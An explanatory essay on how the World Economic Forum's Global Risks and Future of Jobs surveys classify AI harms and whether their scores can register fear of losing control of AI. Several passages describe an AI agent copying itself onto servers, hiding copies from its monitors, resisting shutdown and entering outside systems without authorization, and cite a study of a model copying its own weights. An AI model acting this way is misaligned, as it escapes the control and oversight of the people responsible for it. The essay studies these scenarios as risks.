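# How the World Economic Forum's Global Risks and Future of Jobs reports classify AI

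## What are the two reports, and what would it mean for them to register loss of control?

The World Economic Forum is a non-profit organisation based near Geneva, best known for its annual January meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. People writing about the risks of artificial intelligence often cite two of its publications. The Global Risks Report ranks 33 dangers to the world by how severe experts and leaders expect them to be, one of which is "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" (the AI item, from here on). The Future of Jobs Report combines large employers' expectations of what will happen to jobs over the next five years. Both reports rest mainly on surveys, so they contain opinion, some of it well informed, and neither involves testing AI systems.

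Some researchers fear that people could lose control of AI systems altogether. A high rank for the AI item in the Forum's surveys would show that respondents share this fear only if they had loss of control in mind when they gave their ratings, and if readers have some way of finding that out.

### The Global Risks Report

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) is the 21st edition of the annual report, and it appeared on 14 January 2026, five days before the Davos meeting opened. Two Forum staff, Mark Elsner and Grace Atkinson, formed the core team, and 161 people contributed through the Forum's centres, interviews and workshops. The insurance firms Marsh and Zurich were partners on earlier editions, but the Forum now describes itself as the sole producer. The Forum states in a disclaimer on the opening pages that the findings do not necessarily represent its views or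 those of its members. The ranking comes from the people who answered the survey, so a newspaper that writes "the WEF ranks AI fifth" is being a little imprecise.

The 1,302 respondents answered the Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS) in August and September 2025, and the Forum found them through its own network. Of these, 38% came from business and 24% from academia, with smaller shares from civil society, government and international organisations. The main ranking orders risks by severity score, which is the average of respondents' ratings of a risk's likely impact on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). The Forum adds results from a separate Executive Opinion Survey (EOS), in which over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies name the top five risks to their own country over the next two years.

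The report has two chapters. The first presents the survey results, and the second is a set of longer essays on chosen themes. One of the six essays in the 2026 report, "AI at large", is about AI. Forum staff wrote the essays with help from experts they consulted; the survey respondents did not write them.

According to the World Economic Forum's web page for the 2026 edition, the report is meant to help decision-makers balance current crises against longer-term priorities. Saadia Zahidi, the Forum's managing director, described it as "an early warning system" in remarks carried by TRT World's *Geoeconomic confrontation emerges as top global risk for 2026*. Much of the audience learns of the findings second-hand. MHL News' *Global Risks in 2026* (2026), for instance, reprinted the summary for supply-chain managers.

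Press coverage can leave out details of the survey results. Respondents to a single survey ranked adverse outcomes from AI 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. The Indian Express' *Global Risks Report 2026* reported that these outcomes had "jumped from 30th to fifth in the 10-year outlook", which a reader could easily take for a change since the previous year.

The Forum defines a "global risk" as the possibility of an event or condition that would harm a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources. It does not say how large a proportion is significant. Harm to any one of the three is enough, so a plague that killed millions would qualify for the list even if economies recovered within a year.

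The worst versions of loss of control, such as a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity, would easily meet this definition. Slower versions are harder to classify. Suppose AI systems came to make most important decisions while output kept growing and nobody went hungry. GDP and natural resources would be unharmed, but the definition leaves open whether people are harmed by losing a say in their own affairs.

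The Forum also states in the preface that the report "does not offer predictions". It presents the report as a range of possible futures, written to help prevent or manage them, and acknowledges that it examines worst-case scenarios. A frightening paragraph in "AI at large" therefore describes something that could happen, without estimating how probable it is. The disclaimer fits the survey less well, because one part asks respondents to predict how the political environment and the general outlook will develop. The Forum reports these predictions without adopting them as its own.

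### The Future of Jobs Report

The second publication appears less often, roughly every two years, which the Forum calls "bi-annual". *The Future of Jobs Report 2025*, published on 7 January 2025, is the fifth edition in about a decade. It comes from a different part of the Forum, the Centre for the New Economy and Society, where Till Leopold and five colleagues made up the project team. ADP, Coursera, Indeed and LinkedIn, which hold data on hiring, pay or training, supplied further material.

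The respondents differ too. The Forum surveys chief executives and the heads of personnel, learning and strategy at leading employers. For the 2025 edition, it received 1,043 usable responses from companies that together employ more than 14.1 million people and operate in 55 economies producing 88% of global GDP. The Forum's account of its method says that it aimed for companies with at least 500 employees and excluded small enterprises and informal work. The answers therefore describe large firms' plans as their senior executives see them.

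The Forum wants companies and governments to use the Future of Jobs survey to plan their workforces for the next five years. The report treats AI as one influence among several, and its introductory chapter, *The global labour market landscape in 2025*, discusses technological change alongside other large trends such as the green transition. The best-known result is a figure for net job change, the number of jobs employers are expected to create minus the number expected to disappear. For 2025 to 2030, the Forum put these at 170 million and 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. Unlike the Global Risks Report, this report makes numerical predictions, which the Forum itself calls a "forecast". The Global Risks Report also quotes the 78 million figure, in the discussion of work in "AI at large".

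### Four kinds of harm from AI

People mean quite different things by "AI risk", so it makes sense to turn to specialists for the vocabulary. The broadest group of them wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Over 100 experts guided the work, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The four terms below do not always fit under a single one of those headings.

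Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with AI. For example, a blackmailer might use an image generator to make a fake sexual image of someone and threaten to publish it. The harm comes from the blackmailer's intentions, because the software does what the blackmailer wants.

An accident is unintended harm caused by an AI system failing at its task. For example, lawyers have filed briefs citing nonexistent court decisions generated by a language model. This can seriously harm a client, but a judge or opposing lawyer can look up the decisions, and the firm can stop using the tool the same day.

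Displacement is the loss of jobs because machines or software take over the work. Bengio and colleagues point to online freelance markets, where early evidence suggests that AI has reduced demand for writing and translation. A translator whose clients all switch to software loses her living although the software works properly and its owners remain fully in charge of it. (The Forum's list of risks also uses "displacement" for people driven from their homes, which is a separate matter.)

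Loss of control is the hardest of the four to define. Bengio and colleagues' summary describes scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". That wording goes back to the first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The full chapter is slightly more exact: one or more systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Both definitions require that nobody is in control and that people cannot readily get control back. The second condition separates loss of control from an ordinary accident, even a severe one.

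Other definitions are looser. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that would cover a single misbehaving model that its developer brings back under control after a week. The Safety Report's definition would not, and it is the better one for judging the Forum's reports, because the looser wording would count many everyday failures as the outcome that worries researchers most.

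In the sudden form, for example, a company might give an AI agent access to cloud computing, and the agent might copy itself onto rented servers, hide the copies from the people who monitor it and keep running after the company shuts the original down. Researchers have seen parts of this. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model copied code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), which the experimenters had presented as its own, to new servers when it got the chance. Bengio and colleagues judged from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems still lacked the capabilities for real loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) covers newer experiments on replication and resistance to shutdown, and treats them as evidence about component abilities rather than proof that current systems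 could cause full loss of control. Expert views on what comes next range from finding loss of control implausible to thinking it could end in human extinction.

Gradual loss of control doesn't require any system to disobey anyone. A government might let AI systems draft its budgets, then screen benefit claims, then advise ministers on which laws to pass, saving money at each step. After twenty years, no official would know how to do the work unaided, and rejecting the systems' advice would be too disruptive to consider. Writers on the subject use the term "gradual disempowerment" for people losing influence as AI takes over economic, cultural and political functions.

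Specialists more often distinguish between active and passive loss of control. Active loss occurs when AI systems undermine the people who oversee them, and passive loss occurs when people hand over control by relying heavily on AI. This is close to the distinction between sudden and gradual loss, but a system could also undermine its overseers slowly. The Singapore Consensus includes both kinds in one definition. Bengio and colleagues cover only the active kind in their chapter on loss of control, which they place under malfunctions. They partly cover similar passive scenarios under risks to human autonomy, which they class as a systemic risk alongside labour market risks.

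The four kinds of harm can also overlap. Someone might deliberately release an AI system with instructions to escape human control, which would begin as misuse and become loss of control. Displacement on a large enough scale could contribute to gradual disempowerment, because people whose work nobody needs may have less influence. A company director who says in a survey that she worries about AI and jobs could mean next year's redundancies or something much larger.

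### What counts as registering a concern

Here, a report registers a concern if a reader can identify that concern in it. Either of the Forum's reports could register one in the list of items its survey gives respondents, in the published scores, or in the written chapters. Each of these needs a separate check, because a concern can appear in one and be missing from the others.

The simplest case is the list, where a concern registers if an item or its printed definition names or plainly describes it. The collapse of ice sheets, for example, has no item of its own among the 33 risks, but the Forum names it in the definition of "critical change to Earth systems". That shows only that the Forum put the subject before its respondents, who may have given it no thought.

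Scores must meet a stricter condition. A score registers a concern only if a change in that concern would move a published number in a way that readers could distinguish from a change in another concern. Two items unrelated to AI show the difference. "Inflation" means a sustained rise in prices, so if its score goes up, readers can fairly conclude that respondents worry more about rising prices. "Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards" covers both the deliberate use of such weapons and accidents at power plants and laboratories. Suppose 1,000 people rate this item and the average is 4.0. If a reactor accident then leads 200 of them to raise their rating by one point, the average rises to 4.2. It would also rise to 4.2 if a nuclear threat between two governments led 200 people to do the same. If 200 people raised their rating by one point because they feared war more, and another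 200 lowered theirs by one point because they feared reactors less, the average would stay at 4.0 despite both changes of opinion.

The condition is strict because a higher score for the weapons item shows only that respondents worry more about something the item covers, which may not be nuclear war. If any higher score counted as evidence of growing fear of nuclear war, a rise after a reactor accident would count too, and every item would register everything in its definition. Other published material can also help meet the condition. A second question that separates war from accidents would be enough, and a published count of respondents' free-text comments might be, but readers can't use comments that the Forum doesn't publish.

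The World Economic Forum faces a version of this problem in explaining why the AI item ranked only 30th over the two-year horizon. It suggests that respondents may see these risks as still distant, or may count them as part of other risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. The rank is compatible with both explanations, though they imply very different views of AI risk.

The same condition applies to the Future of Jobs Report, where the score is a figure such as net job change. An employer's forecast of fewer clerks registers a concern about control only if a reader could distinguish it from the same forecast made because software has become cheap.

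A passage in the written chapters registers loss of control if it describes AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop, or a shift of power to such systems that people cannot easily undo. Vague alarm is not enough. The 2026 Global Risks Report has a heading that reads "Technological risks are growing, largely unchecked", where "unchecked" could mean that regulators have been slow or that nobody will be able to control the technology. Even when a passage is clear, the concern it registers is primarily that of the Forum's writers and the experts they consulted. Only the survey answers could show whether the 1,302 respondents share it.

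## How does the Global Risks survey turn opinions into a ranking?

The World Economic Forum bases its ranking of 33 risks on an online questionnaire, which it kept open from 12 August to 22 September 2025. Appendix B of the 2026 report sets out the questions, the rules for discarding responses and the calculation, which is a simple average. The ratings are much harder to interpret, because what people meant by them depends on how the questions were worded and who answered them.

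### The questions

The Forum received 1,564 responses and kept 1,302. A response counted if the person answered at least one question that wasn't about themselves and spent at least two minutes on the survey. The Forum used browser cookies to filter out repeat submissions and dropped partial responses whose IP address and personal details matched a completed one.

Respondents first picked the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026". The Forum ranks the risks by how many respondents picked each one. Geoeconomic confrontation, the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures against rivals, came first with 18%. The AI item came eighth with 4%, or about 50 people. Few respondents picked each of the risks further down the list. Inequality, in tenth place with 3%, had only about 25 more votes than infectious diseases, 16 places lower with 1%.

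The main ranking comes from the next part, in which respondents rated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk on the scale from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. The Forum asked them to consider the impact on populations, the economy or environmental resources worldwide. This part required 66 ratings, and not everyone completed it. The Forum counts 1,105 people who rated at least one risk over at least one of the two periods, but it doesn't say how many rated the AI item. Fewer people probably rated the longer period, as in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023), for which 1,086 people rated at least one risk over two years and 999 did so over ten.

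Respondents could also write free-text answers to explain their choice for 2026 and to nominate a risk they thought was missing from the list. Someone worried about loss of control could have written about it in either place, but might well have seen nothing to nominate, since the AI item covers "negative consequences of advances in AI" of every kind. The Forum's charts for these questions show only tallies and averages, so readers can't learn from them what anyone wrote.

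In later parts of the survey, respondents said which risks were likely to trigger others, and these answers were the basis for a map of connections between risks. Respondents also said which policies would help against the risks they had rated 6 or 7 over ten years. The number of people answering fell as the survey went on, to 934 for the triggers and 738 for the policies.

Respondents also chose between five descriptions of the outlook for the world, from "calm" to "stormy", which means "global catastrophic risks looming". In 2025 the Forum asked for a separate outlook on technology for the first time, and 914 people gave one. This question is the closest in the survey to one about disaster on the scale of the worst AI scenarios. But the technological category covers six of the 33 risks, including cyberattacks and online harassment, so a person could choose "stormy" without thinking about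 AI.

### The respondents

The Forum doesn't say how many people in its network it invited, so outsiders can't calculate a response rate. The technical notes to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) give more detail about who responded to an earlier round. Those answers came from the Forum's own communities, including its Global Shapers network of young people, from professional contacts of the report's advisory board, and from members of the Institute of Risk Management.

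In the latest round, more than three-fifths of respondents came from business or academia, 13% from civil society, and 10% each from government and international organisations. Europe accounted for 37.3% of respondents and Northern America for 19.1%. Southern Asia, which has roughly a quarter of the world's population, accounted for 6.9%, and sub-Saharan Africa for 5.6%. About 60% of respondents were men. Just over half were 50 or older, and 11% were under 30.

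The World Economic Forum gives every respondent equal weight in the global rankings. It does not adjust the answers to match the world's population or to give each sector the same influence, though pollsters often make such adjustments. The averages therefore reflect the views of the people who answered. If executives and academics rate AI differently, the published score is closer to the executives' view because more of them took part.

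For the AI item, expertise matters more than nationality or age. The Forum collects respondents' areas of expertise, but its chart of the sample covers only gender, region, age and type of organisation. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the people who rated the AI item work on AI. The chart also includes all 1,302 respondents, about 15% of whom gave no severity ratings. If they differed from the rest, the chart gives a slightly wrong picture of the group behind the main ranking.

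### The Executive Opinion Survey

The second survey, the EOS, is larger, with over 11,000 respondents. The World Economic Forum ran it between March and June 2025. Executives picked the five biggest risks to their own country from a list of 34, which closely follows the GRPS list, with cyber warfare as a separate entry. The Forum ranks the risks in each economy by how often respondents chose them, and respondents don't rate severity.

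The Forum ranks risks for a group of countries by averaging their national ranks, so Brunei counts as much as Indonesia in the ranking for South-Eastern Asia, where AI came fourth. Executives in three countries, including Germany, chose AI more often than any other risk, and AI was in the top five in 20 countries.

These results seem at odds with the GRPS, where AI ranked 30th over the same length of time. Part of the explanation is that executives were thinking of their own countries, and part is that the two surveys score answers differently. The EOS counts choices, which favors a risk that a minority cares about strongly, while the GRPS average also includes everyone else's low ratings. Suppose that 30 out of 100 people are very worried about AI and the other 70 hardly at all. In the EOS, the 30 would choose AI as one of their five risks. AI would rank high, because the average risk on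 a list of 34 is chosen by about 15 people in 100. In the GRPS, the same 30 people might give AI a 7 and the other 70 a 2. The average would be 3.50, the score that put AI 30th.

The 2022 edition of the Global Risks Report described the EOS question as comparable to one in the GRPS, because the GRPS then also asked people to pick five risks of concern over the next two years. The GRPS has since replaced that question with ratings, so the two rankings now also differ in how they are calculated.

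### The limits of a number from 1 to 7

The highest severity rating is 7, whether the risk is a recession or human extinction. Suppose a respondent expects a long global recession and rates it 7 because of the lost jobs and savings. If she then reaches the AI item and has extinction in mind, the highest rating she can give is another 7. She could go back and lower the recession to a 4, but the question doesn't include an instruction to do so, and the gap between 4 and 7 would still understate the difference between a bad decade and extinction.

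The scale also doesn't measure probability separately. An economist might be almost certain that AI will put many people out of work by 2035, and regard this as serious but manageable. A computer scientist might think AI will probably turn out well, but see one chance in 50 that people lose control of it and die as a result. Both might choose a 5, even though they would support very different policies.

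The Forum doesn't say whether "likely impact" means the damage a risk would do if it occurred, or that damage weighted by the probability that it occurs. The computer scientist should give a 7 on the first reading and perhaps a 2 or a 3 on the second.

Many respondents do seem to take probability into account. Non-weather-related natural disasters, which include asteroid strikes as well as earthquakes and volcanoes, ranked 32nd over two years and last over ten. If respondents had imagined a large asteroid hitting the Earth and rated only the damage, they would probably have ranked the category higher. They more likely marked it down because such disasters are rare, although some may just have had ordinary earthquakes in mind.

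Respondents also seem to have understood the time periods loosely. The next ten years include the next two, so a risk can't do more damage in two years than in ten. Yet geoeconomic confrontation has a lower score over ten years than over two. People probably took the longer period to mean conditions around 2036, which is also how the Forum presents the results. A respondent who expects an AI crisis in 2029 and a recovery by 2036 then has no obvious way to report that crisis.

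Finally, an average treats every step on the scale as the same size, so moving from 1 to 2 adds as much to the total as moving from 6 to 7. Statisticians have argued for decades about whether to average such ratings at all, since the numbers only put answers in order. The objection makes little practical difference for many everyday questions, but it matters more here because the top step covers everything from a severe slump to human extinction.

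### Earlier editions asked about likelihood

For years the Forum asked respondents to rate each risk's likelihood separately from its impact. Zurich's *Global risks landscape 2017* (2017) records that respondents in autumn 2016 rated likelihood from 1 to 7 and impact from 1 to 5, where 5 meant "catastrophic". By the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2021* (2021), both scales ran from 1 to 5, and the likelihood question covered the next ten years.

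In the 2021 edition, the second question helped readers see why respondents worried about a risk. Respondents ranked weapons of mass destruction third for impact, but not among the ten most likely risks. They ranked extreme weather first for likelihood but only eighth for impact. They feared the weapons because of the damage they would do, and the weather because they were nearly sure it would come. A single scale could easily have placed the two risks side by side and hidden that difference.

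The World Economic Forum dropped the likelihood rating in the next edition. Respondents to the 2022 survey ranked the nine risks they thought could do the most damage worldwide over ten years, with nine points for the first, eight for the second and so on. The Forum said in its technical notes that people could answer "with more confidence" by ranking risks than by rating them from 1 to 5, and in the preface that it had refreshed the survey to gather "new and broader insights". Neither remark explains why it stopped asking about likelihood.

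One possible reason is that the question makes little sense for very broad items. AI has already had some adverse outcomes, so the probability of at least some is 100%. To answer usefully, a respondent would need to know which outcome the Forum meant and how bad it had to be. The Forum has not said this was its reason, but anyone bringing the question back would have to deal with this problem.

A year later, in the 2023 edition, the World Economic Forum also dropped the ordering and introduced the present method. Respondents rate risks from 1 to 7 over two and ten years, and the Forum takes a simple average of the ratings. This brought back a longer version of the rating scale that had supposedly made people less confident. Likelihood now appears only in the question about the coming year, where each person names a single risk.

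The old method would not have measured fear of losing control of AI either. Its lowest likelihood rating, "very unlikely", covered both one chance in 20 and one in a million. The highest impact rating covered a pandemic as well as extinction. In the 2021 edition, 50.2% of respondents expected adverse technological advances to become a critical risk in five to ten years. The column for that period has the misleading heading "Existential threats" and also includes "industry collapse".

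### The AI item's scores

The World Economic Forum reports a mean severity for the AI item of 3.50 over two years and 5.28 over ten. In "AI at large", it also charts the percentage of respondents who chose each rating, which gives more detail than the averages. Text copies of the chart scramble the order of the percentages, but the published means limit which percentage could belong to which rating.

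| Rating | Share over two years | Share over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (low) | 6% | 2% |
| 2 | 22% | 6% |
| 3 | 26% | 8% |
| 4 | 21% | 12% |
| 5 | 15% | 22% |
| 6 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 (high) | 4% | 28% |

The ten-year mean can be as high as 5.28 only if 28% is the share of respondents who gave a 7. The order of the two-year column is the most likely one, but a few others would also produce a mean near 3.50. The columns add up to 99% and 101% because of rounding.

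To check the ten-year mean, multiply each rating by its share, add up the results and divide by the total:

(1×2 + 2×6 + 3×8 + 4×12 + 5×22 + 6×23 + 7×28) ÷ 101 = 5.25

The small difference from 5.28 comes from the rounded percentages. The same sum for the two-year column gives 3.48.

About half of the respondents gave the AI item a 6 or a 7 over ten years, compared with about 9% over two. But 16% gave it a 3 or less even over ten years, so there is no consensus that AI will do great harm. The ten-year mean of 5.28 doesn't show this disagreement. It would have been the same if 57% of people had chosen 7 and the other 43% had chosen 3, even though nobody would have chosen a score near the mean.

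Suppose the Forum repeated the survey and a tenth of the respondents moved from 5 to 7. The mean would rise by 0.10 × 2 = 0.20, from 5.28 to 5.48. These people might have read about an AI agent that copied itself onto servers its developers couldn't reach, or their companies might have replaced half the staff with software, or a forged video might have decided an election in their country. The mean would be 5.48 in every case. A reader could not tell from the score which of these concerns had raised it, so by the test set out earlier, the score would not register loss of control.

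Some changes of opinion would not affect the score. Suppose the 28% who gave a 7, the highest score, all did so because of unemployment. If they all became convinced next year that AI could kill everyone, they would still give a 7, and their change of mind would leave the mean at 5.28.

A larger sample wouldn't help with this, because even perfect sampling would show only that opinion had changed, not what respondents had changed their minds about. With ratings this widely spread, a random sample of about 1,000 people would have a margin of error of roughly 0.1 in either direction, so a rise of 0.20 would probably reflect a real change of opinion. The GRPS sample is not random, so that margin understates the uncertainty.

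### Objections to the sample, and the Forum's defence

Some evidence suggests that the choice of respondents affects the results. Future Earth, an international network of sustainability researchers, surveyed scientists about 35 global risks. In its *Global Risks Perceptions Report 2021* (2021), scientists consistently rated both the likelihood and the impact of global risks higher than members of business and economic communities did. Business is the largest group in the GRPS, so the finding suggests that a panel with more scientists would produce higher scores. AI would not necessarily rank higher, because a rank depends on how a risk compares with the others. If scientists rated every risk half a point higher, the order would stay the same.

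The scientists also objected to the list of risks. Future Earth reported that they wanted inequality treated as a risk in its own right. The Forum's 2021 list included digital inequality but not inequality in general. The current list includes inequality, which ranks seventh over both two and ten years. Whether or not the scientists influenced the change, it shows how much a ranking depends on what the Forum chooses to list, since a concern can't reach the top ten unless it is on the list.

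No technological risk appeared among the most severe in the 2022 edition, and the World Economic Forum called this "a possible blind spot in risk perceptions" in its summary. This sensible comment is awkward for anyone who quotes the rankings as expert findings. If respondents could overlook technology in 2021, they could also be overrating or underrating it now, and the survey provides no way to check.

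The Forum's defence is that its survey measures perceptions, as its name indicates, and doesn't claim that the fifth-ranked risk is the fifth most dangerous. In the preface to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025), managing director Saadia Zahidi argued that foresight from "informed, expert views" remains critical for planning, even though the world changes unpredictably. The Forum can also point to broad agreement among its respondents. In the 2026 results, every stakeholder group saw geoeconomic confrontation and misinformation as key risks over the next two years, so a different mix of business people and academics would probably not have changed the top of that list.

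This is a good answer to the complaint that the respondents may be wrong. People in senior positions act on their beliefs, so those beliefs are worth recording even when they are mistaken, and the Forum's network is a reasonable place to find such people. The defence is weaker against the objections to the scale, because the GRPS records a 5 for both the economist who expects unemployment and the computer scientist who fears extinction, and an accurate record of perceptions would distinguish between them.

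## Which AI harms fall under "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", and which under other headings?

The World Economic Forum defines the AI item as "intended or unintended negative consequences of advances in AI and related technological capabilities". The definition includes generative AI and covers consequences for "individuals, businesses, ecosystems and/or economies". Almost every harm associated with AI fits this description. Many of these harms also fit other items on the list of 33, and the Forum's account of its method gives no rule for choosing between them. A respondent who fears deepfakes can express that fear through the AI item, the misinformation item, or both.

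### What the definition covers

The words "intended or unintended" cover all four kinds of harm described earlier. They include misuse, which is intended, and accidents, which are not. They also include job losses when an employer replaces staff with software mainly to save money, whether or not those losses count as intended. Loss of control is covered as an unintended consequence, although the Forum doesn't mention anything like it.

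The list of possible victims leaves out governments, societies and humanity as a whole. As with the Forum's definition of a global risk, a sudden catastrophe fits easily, but gradual disempowerment is harder to place. A respondent could count lost influence as a harm to individuals, but the wording doesn't suggest it.

The definition also contains no examples of harm. For 21 of the 33 items, the World Economic Forum gives a list beginning "includes, but is not limited to", and for another three it lists possible causes. The AI item is one of the nine with neither. Some of the others, such as economic downturn, are clear enough without examples. The closest comparison is "adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", which has almost the same definition as the AI item but does list brain-computer interfaces, biotechnology, geoengineering and quantum computing. The Forum separated AI from that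 item in its *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) and didn't write a new list.

A list of examples like the one for frontier technologies might not have helped much, because that list names only technologies. The equivalent for AI might have been "chatbots, image generators and autonomous weapons", which wouldn't have told anyone whether to consider loss of control. For "online harms", by contrast, the Forum lists actual harms, including harassment and child sexual abuse.

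Respondents may not have seen the definition when they gave their ratings. The Forum says the survey "adopted" the definitions but doesn't say whether respondents were shown them. If they saw only the item names, they probably still had some examples for frontier technologies, because that item's full name includes "quantum, biotech, geoengineering" in brackets. The AI item's name includes no examples.

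### Other items that include harms from AI

None of the other 32 definitions mentions AI. The closest is the definition of "lack of economic opportunity or unemployment", which includes "displacement due to automation or the green transition". Someone who expects software to put millions of people out of work can record that there without using the AI item.

The Forum defines several other risks by the damage, whatever tool causes it. "Misinformation and disinformation" means persistent false information, deliberate or not, that spreads widely and makes the public distrust facts and authority. "Censorship and surveillance" covers watching people or suppressing information on a scale that infringes their rights, so a government's network of face-recognition cameras belongs there. "Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards" covers any release, whether or not a chatbot helped design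 the weapon. "Disruptions to critical infrastructure" covers the shutdown of power, telecommunications or payment systems, with listed causes ranging from cyberattacks to natural disasters.

Two of the Forum's definitions apply only where people are responsible. Cyber insecurity is a vulnerability in digital systems that "cybercriminal or malicious actors" can exploit. "Concentration of strategic resources and technologies" means that "a small number of individuals, businesses or states" control access to something important and can set its price. Concentration therefore covers an AI company that dominates its market, but not a world in which AI systems make the important decisions, because no individual, business or state need be in control of those systems.

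The boundaries between these items have also moved. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025) renamed cyber insecurity "cyber espionage and warfare" and moved cybercrime to an item on crime. It also moved the concentration of technological power from a technological item to an economic one, and added online harms. The Forum restored the name "cyber insecurity" a year later and now includes ransomware among the examples there, although it describes this change only as a renaming. Someone whose fear of AI-written ransomware stayed the same over these three years would have had to look for it under cyber insecurity, then crime, then cyber insecurity again. Some such people may have used the AI item instead.

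The World Economic Forum often discusses AI under the more specific headings. The opening chapter of its *Global Risks 2025* (2025) covers AI-generated video, images, voice and text as part of misinformation, which was a top concern that year. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked only 31st over two years. Respondents who classified harms as the Forum does would have rated misinformation highly because of AI, and would have had one less reason to rate the AI item highly.

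### Eight cases

The table shows how eight harms fit the definitions in the 2026 report. The AI item covers all eight, so the useful question is whether a respondent could have put them under another heading instead.

| Case | Other items that fit | Does the case depend on the AI item? |
|---|---|---|
| A deepfake that influences an election | Misinformation and disinformation | No |
| Ransomware written with AI | Cyber insecurity; disruptions to critical infrastructure | No |
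| Layoffs after a company automates | Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | No |
| A pathogen engineered with AI | Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards; infectious diseases | No |
| Military escalation by automated systems | State-based armed conflict | No |
| A biased lending model | Erosion of human rights; lack of economic opportunity | No, though neither item mentions software |
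| An AI agent entering outside systems without authorization | Cyber insecurity, at a stretch | Almost entirely |
| Gradual disempowerment | None | Yes |

An engineered pathogen could fall under four headings, more than any of the other harms here. Besides the AI and weapons items, it could count under infectious diseases, which includes "man-made pathogens", or under frontier technologies, which includes biotechnology. If more respondents came to fear such a pathogen, all four scores might rise a little, and readers would have trouble recognising the cause.

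Military escalation is a less obvious case, because it could involve machines acting faster than anyone can supervise them. In "AI at large", the World Economic Forum describes an automated early-warning system that misreads a missile test and provokes a response from the other side's AI, starting a war by technical error that commanders might have no time to stop. A war between states still belongs under armed conflict, however it started. If it went nuclear, it would also belong under the weapons item, since that item's definition includes accidental release.

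The lending model fits partly under two other headings. Suppose a bank's software rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than other applicants with the same income and credit history. The Forum includes non-discrimination among the rights whose erosion counts as a global risk, and it lists unequal access to economic opportunities under the heading of lack of economic opportunity. A respondent worried about such models could choose either item, but would have to think of the problem as one of rights or opportunity rather than technology.

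The AI agent is harder to place. A company might ask an agent to collect market data, and the agent might, without being told to, guess a password and enter a competitor's server to get it. The weak password is a vulnerability that criminals could have exploited, so there is some case for choosing cyber insecurity. But no criminal was involved and the company meant no harm, so a respondent would have to treat the agent itself as a "malicious actor", a phrase that most people would take to mean a person or a state. The definition fits even less well if the agent then hides copies of itself and the company can't find them, because the main problem is no longer the competitor's password. The company would be starting to lose control of the agent, and only the AI item clearly covers that.

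Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit under any other heading. In the earlier example, government officials can no longer draft a budget or reject the advice of their AI systems. Concentration doesn't fit, since nobody holds the power that the officials have lost. Erosion of human rights comes closer, but the Forum's examples include free expression, peaceful assembly and privacy, and citizens could keep all of these while their votes mattered less and less.

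Some respondents might not consider gradual disempowerment a risk in the Forum's sense. The Forum separately defines "structural forces" as long-term shifts in how the main elements of the global landscape relate to each other. One of them is technological acceleration, which the Forum says could "blur boundaries between technology and humanity". It says such shifts are not risks in themselves, and respondents don't rate them. A slow transfer of decisions from people to AI systems fits that description rather well.

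### Could the AI item measure loss of control by elimination?

Most AI harms also fit under a more specific heading. If every respondent used those headings, deepfakes would count as misinformation, ransomware as cyber insecurity and layoffs as unemployment. The AI item would then cover little except runaway agents and gradual disempowerment, and its ten-year score of 5.28 would be striking evidence of concern about losing control of AI.

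The argument fails if respondents count the same harm twice, and the best evidence suggests they do. In the 2024 edition's chapter "AI in charge", the World Economic Forum lists respondents' main concerns about AI: misinformation, job loss, criminal use and cyberattacks, bias and discrimination, use in critical decisions by organizations and states, and use in weapons and warfare. The Forum also mentions the possibility of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI that learns to accomplish any human or animal task.

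Most of these concerns also fit other items in the 2024 survey, which listed misinformation, unemployment, cyber insecurity and armed conflict separately. Respondents still raised these subjects when explaining their worries about AI, so they evidently didn't reserve the AI item for harms that no other item covered.

Two of the concerns, the use of AI for critical decisions and AGI, are closer to loss of control. Using AI for critical decisions could lead to gradual disempowerment if officials came to depend on it, but a respondent may just as well have been thinking of a hospital that relies on a faulty diagnostic tool. AGI is a capability rather than a harm, and people might fear it because it would make their jobs worthless, because a single company would own it, or because nobody could control it. The Forum doesn't say how many respondents mentioned each concern or what they feared from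 AGI, so the list shows that some had thought about very advanced AI but not how many worried about control.

The Forum also doesn't say how it gathered the list. The likely source is a follow-up question described in the 2024 edition, which required anyone who gave a risk the highest score, a 7, to identify "areas of particular concern" about it. If so, the list reflects the most worried respondents, and people who gave AI a 5 may have had other harms in mind. The Forum asked the question again for the 2025 edition, but its description of the 2026 survey doesn't include it. In 2026, 28% of those who rated the AI item, or up to about 300 people, gave it a 7 over ten years. A count of their answers would have been useful because it would have shown which concerns were most common among them.

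Respondents' preferred remedies are another clue, though a weak one, that misinformation was prominent in many of their minds. In the 2024 edition, the World Economic Forum reports that respondents who rated the AI item highly (6 or 7) over ten years saw public awareness and education as one of the most effective ways to reduce its risks. Education can help people spot deepfakes, but it would do little to stop an agent that had escaped its developer. However, respondents also favoured national regulation and global treaties, which someone worried about loss of control might well choose.

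### The map of connected risks

The 2026 report also contains a map of the risks that respondents connected with AI. To build it, the World Economic Forum showed each respondent ten risks chosen at random from the 33. For each one, the respondent could choose up to five other risks that it was likely to trigger. If all 934 respondents completed the task, about 280 would have seen the AI item (934 × 10 ÷ 33 = 283).

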